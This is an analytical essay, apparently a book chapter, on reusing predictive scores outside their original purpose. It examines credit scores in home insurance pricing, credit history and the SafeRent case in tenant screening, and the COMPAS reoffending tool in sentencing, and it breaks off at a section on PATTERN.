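A score can predict claims without having much effect on prices. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measures that effect using records of 70 million home insurance policies from 2015 to 2024, counting each year of a policy separately. It links the policies to mortgage records and to a commercial model's estimate of each property's expected annual disaster losses. It then divides the owners into fifths by their credit score when they took out the mortgage, with the lowest fifth below 671 and the highest above 787.

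The researchers compared owners with the same amount of cover and the same deductible (the part of a loss the owner bears), and adjusted for year, state and expected disaster losses. In 2024, the fifth of owners with the lowest credit scores paid about $550 a year more than the fifth with the highest, a gap of about 24%. The gap averaged $354 over the decade. Without the adjustment for disaster risk it was $336, so living in more dangerous places does not explain why people with low scores paid more. Disaster risk mattered about as much as credit, and moving from the least exposed fifth of homes to the most exposed raised the premium by about $360.

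Among homes that changed hands, owners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid $293 more for insurance than owners in the highest fifth. When Blonz and colleagues compared successive owners of the same house, the gap was still $218, so most of it reflected differences between owners rather than between houses. Homes that sell may not be typical of all homes, however.

These amounts matter because mortgage lenders usually require insurance. For owners with the lowest scores, the premium rose from about 17% of the mortgage payment in 2020 to 24% in 2024. In states that allow credit-based pricing, a borrower with a score of 620 pays about 0.4% of the mortgage balance more in interest each year than one with a score of 800, and roughly the same extra amount for insurance.

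### Washington's short ban

Some of the $550 gap may come from other differences between people with low and high scores. People with good credit may have made fewer claims, shop around more, or get a discount for insuring a car with the same company. Washington State's brief ban on insurers' use of credit helped separate the effects of these differences from the effect of using credit to set prices.

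In March 2021 the state's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule against using credit information to price home, car and renters' insurance. He argued that the pandemic and related payment relief had made credit histories unreliable. The rule took effect in June, but insurers challenged it and a court overturned it in October. He tried again in 2022, and a court ended that attempt in August.

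Most policies renew once a year, so some owners renewed during the ban and similar owners renewed just before it. Blonz and colleagues followed the same mortgages from one renewal to the next, which controlled for the house and any fixed traits of the owner. Under the ban, annual premiums fell by about $175 for owners in the lowest credit fifth and rose by about $100 for those in the highest, relative to the middle fifth. The groups' premiums had not been diverging before the ban. In a separate comparison of policies that renewed in October 2021, the ban had removed about 70% of the gap in premiums between credit groups. By September 2022 the gap had returned to its earlier size.

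The state allowed insurers to replace their credit factors with a "neutral factor" that kept total premiums the same, so one group's savings came largely from higher premiums for another. The remaining 30% of the gap may reflect other information correlated with credit, or insurers that had not fully changed their prices by October.

After bans on credit checks, employers asked for more degrees and experience. But Washington's insurers found no equally good substitute for credit, though they had only a few months to look. California, Maryland and Massachusetts have banned credit-based pricing of home insurance for much longer, and the gap there is also less than half as large as elsewhere. This comparison is less reliable than the Washington one because the three states regulate insurance differently in other ways.

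The Washington ban had no clear effect on how much cover people bought or on missed mortgage payments. Rona-Tas's concept of enhanced performativity implies that insurance surcharges push people into default, and this result does not support that. But the ban is a weak test, because it saved people money at a rate of $175 a year for only a few months.

### Damage and the decision to file

Insurance scores predict claims, and a claim requires both some damage and a decision to report it. Blonz and colleagues set this out in a formula, which in plain notation is:

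expected claims = chance of a damaging event × average damage if it happens × chance that the owner files a claim

Suppose a house has a 5% chance each year of suffering $10,000 of damage. Its expected damage is $500 a year. If the owner would file a claim 60% of the time, the expected claims are $300. If the owner would file 75% of the time, they are $375. The second owner costs the insurer 25% more, although the houses are identical and equally likely to be damaged. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the deductible.)

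Savings could easily create such a difference. If a burst pipe does $1,500 of damage to a house with a $1,000 deductible, a claim would bring in only $500 and might raise later premiums. An owner with savings may prefer to pay for the repair, but one who cannot find or borrow that $500 has to claim. People with low credit scores tend to have less saved and pay more to borrow.

Blonz and colleagues had no claims records for individual owners, so they tested this explanation and its rivals indirectly:

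- **Neglected maintenance.** Owners short of money might put off repairs until something breaks. Adjusting for the age of the house barely changed the gap, however, and among houses less than 15 years old it was still $305.
- **Dubious claims.** If low-scoring owners filed more claims that insurers had to fight, the gap should be wider in states where insurers spend more on legal costs. It was not.
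- **More frequent filing.** Treasury data for 2018 to 2022 show more claims in ZIP codes with lower average credit scores. The average claim there was smaller, but total losses were still higher relative to the amount of cover.

The ZIP code pattern fits the idea that people with little savings file claims for small losses. But cheaper houses would also produce smaller claims, and an average for a ZIP code does not show which residents filed.

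The researchers also use prices to support the filing explanation. By 2024, each extra dollar of expected disaster loss added about $1.10 to premiums for owners in the lowest fifth of credit scores and about $0.90 for those in the highest. They take this as a sign that insurers expect low-scoring owners to claim more often for the same damage. For a house with the average expected disaster loss of $340, the difference is $68, which is 19% of the average premium gap over the decade but only about 12% of the $550 gap in 2024.

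An insurer that simply multiplied the whole premium by a credit factor would produce the same pattern, whatever its reason for doing so. Allstate's prices in Oklahoma look much like this. Blonz and colleagues worked through the company's March 2025 filing for one hypothetical house and changed only the owner's insurance score. The premium rose by about 17% with every 100 points, from $5,775 at the best score they tried to $9,334 at the worst. (Higher numbers on Allstate's scale appear to mean more risk.)

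More frequent filing is therefore the most plausible of the explanations they tested, but they describe their tests as suggestive, not conclusive. Researchers would need data on unreported damage, which claims records leave out, to tell whether people file more often or have more damage. The FTC was no more certain about why scores predict car insurance claims. It considered caution, financial stress, miles driven and poor maintenance, but could test only poor maintenance. The scores predicted claims almost as well for the newest cars as for the oldest, so maintenance was not the main reason.

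### Why another estimate is four times as large

In 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and the Climate and Community Institute, two groups that want to ban the practice, published a much higher figure. *Penalized*, by Birss, Cornelissen and colleagues, reports that a typical homeowner with a low credit score pays 99% more than one with a high score, or $1,996 a year.

Their figure comes from 608,105 test quotes, not from premiums that people paid. The quotes are for August 2024 and cover six of the largest insurers in each state. Each quote is the price a hypothetical owner would get under an insurer's filed rates. Only the ZIP code and credit score vary, while 157 other characteristics are held constant. The low score was about 630 and the high score about 820. The gap between them is a little wider than the gap between the top and bottom fifths, but not wide enough to explain the difference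 between 24% and 99%.

Shopping around probably explains more of the difference. Suppose one insurer quotes $2,000 to an owner with good credit and $4,000 to an owner with bad credit, while a second insurer quotes $2,400 and $2,600. The penalties for bad credit are 100% and 8%, which average 54%. But if both owners choose the cheaper quote, they pay $2,000 and $2,600, a gap of 30%. Owners with bad credit have good reason to avoid the insurers that penalise it most, and test quotes don't reflect this.

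Two other differences also narrow the gap that Blonz and colleagues measured. They used lenders' credit scores as a stand-in for the insurers' own, which puts some people in the wrong credit group. Their national sample also includes the three states with bans, which Birss and colleagues left out of their average.

Birss and colleagues prefer quotes because researchers who work from premiums may not reproduce the insurers' formulas correctly. That is a good reason to use quotes to measure how much a company charges for a low score, but premiums are a better guide to what people with low scores end up paying.

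The two studies are harder to reconcile on Washington. The test quotes show a penalty of only 9% there in August 2024, the lowest in any state without a ban, but Blonz and colleagues found that the old gap had returned two years earlier. Some of the quoted insurers may have kept credit out of their prices for new customers, but neither study shows this.

### Accuracy and fairness

Insurers defend the scores by arguing that people should pay for the risk they bring. When the FTC published its study, David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, said that scores reduce the "subsidization of bad risks by good ones". PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007) quotes him as adding that most customers therefore pay less.

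Competition makes it hard for one insurer to ignore a useful predictor. If two equally large groups of customers cost $800 and $1,200 a year per customer to insure, a company that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone at least $1,000 to cover its costs. A rival that can tell them apart can offer the $800 group a price of $900, leaving the first company with customers who cost $1,200 each. The FTC adds that better prediction may make insurers more willing to cover risky customers, though it had little data on the size of this benefit.

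For this argument to hold, the score must predict claims and the surcharge must match the extra cost. Neither large study checked whether the surcharge does. Blonz and colleagues had data on premiums but not on individual claims. The FTC had data on claims, but most of the premiums in its data probably predated the use of scores, so it used predicted claims as a substitute for prices.

The FTC also found that using the scores raised the average predicted cost of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers. To test whether the scores were merely a proxy for race, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model. The increases fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%. The scores also predicted claims within each group. The FTC tried but failed to build a score that predicted as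 well with smaller differences between groups.

The FTC's commissioners voted 4–1 to issue the report, according to the agency's announcement (FTC, 2007). In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on race. The FTC's test shows that the scores are more than a proxy for race, but not that the higher prices are acceptable. A customer charged 10% more still pays the full increase, even if only about 1 percentage point of it came from a proxy effect.

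The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied this disagreement in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), analysing over 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from public debates about credit scores in car insurance. American insurance law largely follows the principle of actuarial fairness, under which a price is fair if it matches the customer's expected cost. By that standard, the argument should have ended once regulators accepted that the scores predicted claims, but they went on asking why the scores did so.

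Insurers replied that nobody can prove the cause behind any pricing factor. Kiviat thinks this missed the point, because regulators wanted a plausible explanation, not proof, so they could judge whether customers with low scores deserved to pay more. A higher price seemed reasonable to them if careless people both forget bills and drive badly, but not if poverty leads to both low scores and more claims. In 2009 the insurance commissioner of Arkansas pointed out that someone on the minimum wage has to claim for a few hundred dollars of damage that a richer driver would pay for themselves. This is the last term in the claims formula. The score may predict costs equally well under either explanation, so its accuracy cannot show which customers deserve a surcharge.

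Many states responded by making exceptions. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part lists "extraordinary life circumstances", including serious illness, divorce, the death of a close relative, job loss and military deployment overseas. Kiviat points out that legislators were willing to excuse bad luck, but hardly any asked whether people whose good credit came from good luck deserved their discount. Someone has to pay for each exception, as the high-scoring owners in Washington did.

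The objection also applies to many factors besides credit. Insurers charge people more for being young or for living where hail is common, though few people are to blame for either. But in a nationally representative survey, Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* found that Americans draw strong moral distinctions between types of data, even after being told that the data predict claims.

### Bans and bills

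California and Massachusetts ban insurers from using credit to price home or car insurance. Maryland bans this for home insurance, and Hawaii bans it for car insurance. Most other states have milder rules, such as forbidding insurers to refuse or cancel a policy solely because of credit.

Birss and colleagues want every state to ban the use of credit scores in home insurance. They argue that a ban does not raise prices, citing average premiums in California, Maryland and Massachusetts that are about half the national average. This is weak evidence, since premiums also depend on storms, building costs and how strictly a state controls prices. Washington's experience is more informative. Its ban raised some premiums and lowered others.

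Legislators proposed several new bans in 2026. A New York bill of 6 March would stop car insurers from using credit scores, ZIP codes, income or education, according to Insurance Business' *New York proposes credit score ban, zip code limits in auto insurance* (2026). The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 5608* (2026), introduced on 16 February, would cover home, car and other personal insurance. The newsletter Briefs also lists pending bills in Iowa, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

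In Virginia, Republican senator Emily Jordan told a House panel that her car insurance bill would protect people who had been through hardship. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Should credit shape pricing*, Virginia barred insurers from using credit reports at renewal until 2003, when legislators formally allowed them.

All of these bills were still proposals when the sources described them. Earlier attempts seldom succeeded. Kiviat counted dozens of proposed bans over 25 years, but only two, the Massachusetts ban for cars and the Maryland ban for homes, passed after a long legislative debate. When polls in 2006 suggested that Oregon's voters would approve a ban, the industry spent $5 million on messages in favour of credit scoring. Its most effective argument was that people with good credit would have to subsidise people with bad credit.

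## Credit history in tenant screening

American landlords use credit history to choose tenants, but there is less public evidence for this use than for insurance, where the FTC could test scores against claims. The vast majority of landlords and tenant-screening companies check applicants' credit, according to guidance from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2024). Hundreds of screening companies together earn about $1 billion a year in revenue. They typically combine credit reports with eviction and criminal court records, and many give the landlord a score or a recommendation to accept or refuse the applicant.

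### The SafeRent Score

The lawsuit *Louis v. SafeRent* gives an unusually detailed view of one such score. Two tenants, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, and a charity, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, sued SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts in 2022. Their complaint gives only their side, but it often quotes SafeRent's marketing and landlords' emails.

The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. SafeRent said it chose and weighted factors by how well they predicted "lease performance". It disclosed that it used credit bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history, but kept the weights secret. In its marketing, SafeRent told landlords to expect an applicant with a score of 395 to outperform one with 385, and described high scorers as people who pay on time, look after the property and stay longer.

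SafeRent built this score for choosing tenants, so a landlord who uses it that way is using it as intended. The off-label use happens earlier, when credit records and scores meant for lenders are used as inputs to a tenant score. SafeRent itself claimed that the resulting score predicts how tenants behave.

Landlords could not change SafeRent's formula, but they chose their own cut-offs with the company's advice. For example, a landlord might accept anyone scoring 500 or more, refuse anyone below 450, and ask those in between for a larger deposit. According to the plaintiffs, landlords received the score and an "approve" or "deny" result, without the credit and eviction details behind it. One property manager defended this as fair and good for applicants' privacy, writing, "We really don't need to know anything else". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which helped bring the case, reports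 that other landlords also receive only a score or recommendation.

### Two refused applicants

In spring 2021 Louis applied for a flat in Malden, near Boston. She had a federal housing voucher for low-income tenants, which would pay about 69% of the rent directly to the landlord. On 27 May the management company told her that her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She rented a flat elsewhere for $200 a month more.

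The manager of a different property rejected an application from Douglas, who also had a voucher, because of her credit history and an eviction record. She explained that she was evicted because her former landlord wanted the flat for a relative. The manager accepted her after a housing group intervened, and the complaint says she has paid on time since.

Even a good score will lead landlords to reject some applicants who would have paid, so two cases cannot show how often the score is wrong. But Louis's case shows what a landlord can lose by relying on the score alone. Sixteen years of rent payments are much closer to the outcome a landlord cares about than an unpaid credit card bill.

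### Why a voucher changes the calculation

The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's algorithm ignored vouchers, but they did not say why. One possible reason is that credit bureau and court records do not show who has a voucher. But SafeRent's marketing also mentioned data from rental applications, so the company may have been able to ask applicants whether they had one.

A voucher reduces what the landlord can lose. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month and a tenant has a 10% chance of not paying each month. The landlord's expected monthly loss is $200. If a public agency pays 70% of the rent, only $600 is at risk and the expected loss falls to $60, the same as for an unsubsidised tenant with a 3% risk of non-payment.

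The cut-off should therefore differ too. A landlord who will accept an expected loss of up to $100 a month should refuse unsubsidised tenants whose risk is above 5%, but voucher holders only if their risk is above about 17%. Even if a score ranked both groups perfectly, a single cut-off would reject voucher holders with a lower expected loss than some of the applicants it accepted.

The 70% in this example is realistic. In Massachusetts in 2021, public agencies paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher holder, and tenants paid $423 in rent and utilities.

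Vouchers may also make tenants more likely to pay their own share of the rent. The subsidy rises if the tenant's income falls, so their share should stay affordable. A bad credit record from before the voucher shows how someone coped without that help, so the problem of past treatment applies here too. HUD similarly advises landlords that old credit problems are weak evidence about applicants who have since received rental assistance.

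Landlords still bear some risk when they rent to voucher holders. Suppose each missed payment also costs the landlord an average of $1,000 in legal fees, damage and time without a tenant, none of which the agency covers. The expected loss is then $300 for the unsubsidised tenant and $160 for the voucher holder. This makes the voucher holder equivalent to an unsubsidised tenant with a risk of about 5%, compared with 3% without these costs. The voucher still reduces the expected loss considerably, but landlords have some reason to screen voucher holders.

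### What the court decided

The plaintiffs accused SafeRent of breaking the Fair Housing Act, mainly through disparate impact, which means disproportionately harming a protected group, intentionally or not. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants got lower SafeRent Scores because they had worse credit histories on average. HUD cites median credit scores of 627 for Black people, 667 for Hispanic people and 727 for white people in August 2021.

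Under the test that HUD describes, the plaintiff must first prove a difference in outcomes. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as finding tenants who will pay. The score's accuracy becomes an issue at this second step. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of voucher holders, the group for whom relying on credit history would be hardest to justify. They also proposed alternatives, such as ignoring debts unrelated to renting or considering them only when an applicant had no landlord references.

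SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that landlords made the final decisions. In January 2023, the US Justice Department and HUD filed a statement saying that the Fair Housing Act can apply to companies that screen tenants. In July, Judge Angel Kelley let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed. According to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, she held that SafeRent was subject to the act and that the plaintiffs had made a plausible claim of disparate impact. She dismissed their claims under a state consumer protection law, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

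At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore did not establish that the scores were discriminatory or inaccurate.

Six days earlier, SafeRent had won at trial on the housing claims in a Connecticut case over criminal-record screening. The case began when the company was called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. According to HUD's guidance, the housing claims failed because the plaintiffs had not proved that the company itself made housing unavailable. The ruling, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (Bryant, 2023), still awarded one plaintiff $4,000 in damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

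The Massachusetts case never reached trial. On 20 November 2024, Kelley approved a $2.275 million settlement, under which SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that an outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new screening score SafeRent develops. SafeRent admitted no fault and said it still believed its scores complied with the law, but that litigation was slow and expensive.

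### Does credit history predict paying rent?

In its 2024 guidance, HUD said it knew of no research showing that credit reports or scores accurately predict whether a tenancy will go well. Screening companies may have unpublished evidence. HUD also said its advice on credit would not apply to a new score designed for tenancies and proven predictive.

The plaintiffs cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey as evidence that people prioritize rent over other bills. Among all adults, 7% expected to leave a credit card bill unpaid, compared with 4% for rent or a mortgage. Among people who expected to miss at least one bill, the figures were 45% and 23%.

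These figures show that people often miss a card payment without missing rent, but they do not show that credit history is useless for predicting missed rent. Suppose 7 of 100 adults miss a card payment and 4 miss a housing payment. If all 4 are among the 7, a missed card payment is an excellent warning sign, even though most people put housing first. If none are, it is no warning. The survey figures cited in the complaint do not give the overlap.

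Credit files also leave out much of what a landlord would want to know, including income, savings and, usually, rent paid on time. A tenant who falls behind on a credit card to keep up with the rent gets a worse credit record, even though that choice suggests the landlord will be paid.

Some tenant screening companies make a similar criticism of generic credit scores. *Rental Applications Are Down*, an article for property managers by the credit bureau TransUnion, explains that these scores were designed to predict loan repayment and may handle renters' often short credit histories badly. TransUnion's alternative, ResidentScore, uses data from 2.7 million renters and more than 1,500 attributes to predict eviction. The company says it performs 7% better than generic credit scores.

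The 7% figure comes from the vendor, TransUnion, which does not say what it measures. If a generic score had an AUC of 0.70 for evictions, a 7% increase could mean 0.75, or 0.71 if TransUnion counted only the part above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The figure could also refer to how many more evictions TransUnion's score identified among the riskiest applicants.

The 7% figure is also consistent with two different conclusions about credit history. If generic scores already predict evictions fairly well, landlords who use them are not making a large mistake, and ResidentScore is slightly better. If generic scores are barely better than guessing, so is ResidentScore, even with a 7% gain. Determining which is right requires knowing how accurate both scores are, preferably as measured by someone who sells neither.

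Even an independent test would be limited, because landlords see how tenants behave only after accepting them. Low-scoring applicants who got a flat may have had good references or a steady job. If so, they would probably pay more reliably than the low scorers whom landlords refused, and a study of accepted tenants would make the score look less useful than it is. A landlord could reduce this problem by accepting some low-scoring applicants at random and recording their payments, but would have to bear any losses.

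### Evictions as the outcome

Refitting a score to predict evictions makes it more relevant to the landlord's decision, but does not fix mistakes in the credit files. Eviction data also have problems. TransUnion describes its outcome as "eviction risk", which could mean a landlord filing a case, a court ruling against the tenant, or the tenant having to leave. Filings are the easiest of these to collect, but a poor measure of whether someone paid the rent.

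A filing over unpaid rent, like an insurance claim, requires both an event and a decision to act on it:

chance of a filing = chance that the tenant falls behind × chance that the landlord then files

Suppose 10% of tenants fall behind on rent at each of two companies. One company files for eviction against 80% of those who fall behind and the other against 20%, so their filing rates are 8% and 2% of all tenants. A score fitted to filings would rate the first company's tenants as four times as risky, although they pay just as reliably. If those tenants also tend to have short credit histories, the score could be lower for applicants with short histories everywhere.

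Some eviction filings have nothing to do with unpaid rent, as Douglas's account illustrates, and others fail in court. Screening reports tend to include them whatever the result, although HUD says that a case the tenant won has no relevance to a new application. HUD also cites a large study in which 22% of eviction records were false or unclear about how the case ended.

These problems affect a score twice if its builder uses old filings as a predictor and new filings as the outcome. A tenant whom a landlord wrongly took to court may also have to accept a more expensive flat and then struggle to pay the rent. This would be another example of enhanced performativity, because the old filing would help cause a new one.

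Landlords can still reasonably want to predict evictions, which are expensive and can happen to tenants who pay on time but damage the property or disturb the neighbours. It would be better to fit a model to court judgments for unpaid rent than to eviction filings, because a judgment shows that the landlord's claim succeeded. Rent ledgers would be better still for predicting payment, because they would include tenants who fell behind and caught up, and tenants whose landlords never went to court.

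### The federal retreat

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory it supported in the SafeRent case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule, which contains the three-step test, and leave the question to the courts. HUD argued that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law and that its rule had not kept up with their decisions.

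The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) issued a supplement that would also remove disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. HUD argued that such provisions push organisations to consider race to avoid unequal outcomes. It opened a new 60-day comment period on 10 August for the added changes only.

Disparate-impact claims in housing would remain available if the rule were deleted, because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, a note from the law firm Nixon Peabody, Kelly (2026) expects private lawsuits to continue and courts to return to the standards they used before HUD had a rule. Landlords may then find it harder to know what the law requires. States can also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would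 keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

HUD has also withdrawn much of its advice on how to follow the Fair Housing Act. In April 2026, its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) listed eight documents withdrawn the previous September. One was guidance on digital advertising, issued on the same day in 2024 as the tenant-screening guidance. It had warned that targeted advertisements could unlawfully exclude protected groups even if nobody intended this (Oberdorfer, *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices*, 2026). In July, HUD announced the withdrawal of 13 more documents, including advice on criminal records and on restrictions based on a tenant's source of income, such as a voucher (Williams, *HUD Publishes Federal Register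 Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, 2026).

The 2024 tenant-screening guidance is on neither list. But HUD said in April that it was still reviewing its remaining guidance, and that its policy was to keep only documents that are necessary and that make compliance less burdensome.

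## Reoffending risk scores in sentencing and release

Criminal courts and prisons use scores that rank people by how likely they are to offend again. Much of the argument about reusing these scores concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from the American company Northpointe. Staff fill in a questionnaire using a person's criminal file and an interview. One part of the tool identifies needs, such as housing, work or treatment for substance abuse. The other scores the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. The risk scores depend mostly on criminal history, but Northpointe treats the exact weights as a trade secret.

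### From supervision to sentencing

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes COMPAS as a tool to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites this guide and explains how such tools spread. Probation and parole departments used them first, to choose supervision and treatment. In 2007 an association of state chief justices called for sentencing practices that reduce reoffending, and several states passed laws requiring judges to see risk assessments. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS in 2012, and judges there received the results attached to the presentence report, a background report on the defendant.

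Tim Brennan, the developer of COMPAS, has said that he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). He testified to this in the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the judge had seen Zilly's high score for violence, rejected a plea deal for a year in the county jail and sent him to prison for two years. After Brennan's testimony, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence in the first place without COMPAS.

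### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge also mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

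Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He said that Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly used his sex as a factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, that a judge would weigh the score alongside facts about him, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate.

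The first of these answers is weak. Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times, but could not find out how much those arrests added to his score or whether that amount was reasonable.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of probation and supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

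- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
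- its makers intended it for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing

The last warning is in effect a notice of off-label use. The court expected the list to change as new evidence appeared, and said a Wisconsin validation study would be a reason to revise the fourth warning.

Permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. The court allows a judge to use the score when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but a judge who decides they cannot will usually send them to prison, so the score can still influence imprisonment. Diversion creates a similar problem. If two people heading for prison differ only in their scores, and a judge diverts one because of a low score, the other goes to prison because of a high score.

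Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. This distinction is hard to enforce because an appeal court mostly has the judge's own account of what influenced the sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the higher court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Zilly's judge said his first sentence would have been different without the score. Neither judge could be certain, because people are not good at ignoring the influence of a number they have already seen.

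Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, Northpointe's successor, equivant, describes the ruling as affirming the tool's use in sentencing, although it also quotes the condition that judges observe the court's limits.

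### Predicting conduct and judging desert

Insurers that reused credit records could refit them to predict claims. A sentencing court cannot refit a risk score in the same way, because its decision depends partly on what the offender deserves, which no dataset records. An analyst could fit a score to past sentences, but it would predict what judges had done, including their mistakes.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court called risk assessment a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because sentences serve several purposes. One of its justices had earlier listed these as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public. A forecast of reoffending is relevant to rehabilitation and public protection, but not to retribution, because it does not measure how blameworthy the crime was.

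Some facts that raise a risk score can also be reasons for leniency or treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. Yet courts have often treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature. When drug use contributes to a high score, a treatment planner has a reason to offer a place on a programme, while a judge worried about public safety may see a reason for a longer term. The score's accuracy does not help to choose between treatment and a longer term.

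One compromise is to base the range of possible sentences on what the offender deserves and use risk to choose within that range. If a burglary deserves two to four years, a low-risk burglar might get two and a high-risk burglar four, but no burglar would get five because of risk. The court quotes scholars who make the narrower point that risk should never justify a longer sentence than an offender morally deserves. The compromise still allows two equally blameworthy people to serve very different terms, so someone who thinks that equal blame requires equal punishment will reject it however good the score is.

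Even a judge concerned only with public protection needs to know how a sentence would change a person's risk of reoffending, as well as how high that risk is. Locking up a high-risk person for longer keeps them from committing crimes outside prison during that time, but may make later crimes more or less likely. The American Bar Association has warned that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones can make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. Like the pneumonia model that made asthma look safe, a risk score cannot show how people would do under different decisions, because it reflects what they did after the sentences and supervision they received.

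### Scores against a judge's intuition

Defenders of the scores reply that judges who reject a flawed score will still predict reoffending, but informally. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made this argument too, noting that judges and corrections officers had often relied on intuition or standard practice to decide whether someone needed treatment or how long supervision should last. A judge's informal method is also even more secret than Northpointe's formula.

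It is unclear how much better COMPAS does. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. The department's own 2010 study was more favourable. It reported 0.70 for general reoffending, which meets the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell short of it. A review that Wisconsin cited gave a range of 0.50 to 0.73. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case the bottom of the range is no better than guessing. Another study, which Abrahamson cited, found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. This finding supports using statistical prediction, but it does not support paying for a secret formula.

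Experiments on RisCanvi, a Catalan tool, suggest that much of the benefit may come from collecting the right facts. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, told El País (2021) that its AUC was about 0.7 and that people given the same 43 items did roughly as well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites evidence that laypeople and experts both tend to overestimate reoffending, and that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model.

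To be useful, better predictions must also lead to better decisions. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. One reason was that judges kept treating young defendants leniently despite their high risk.

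That leniency may have been a judgment about blame, but a researcher who looked only at reoffending would count it as a prediction error. If it was a judgment about blame, studies that compare judges with algorithms on prediction alone will make judges look worse at their job than they are. But Virginia's experience weakens the practical case for the scores, because judges will not fully act on one of the strongest predictors.

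### PATTERN during the pandemic

Release decisions are closer than sentencing decisions to what risk scores are built for. The US Justice Department developed PATTERN, a score for federal prisoners, under the First Step Act of 2018. It predicts whether someone will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programmes, and those PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier.

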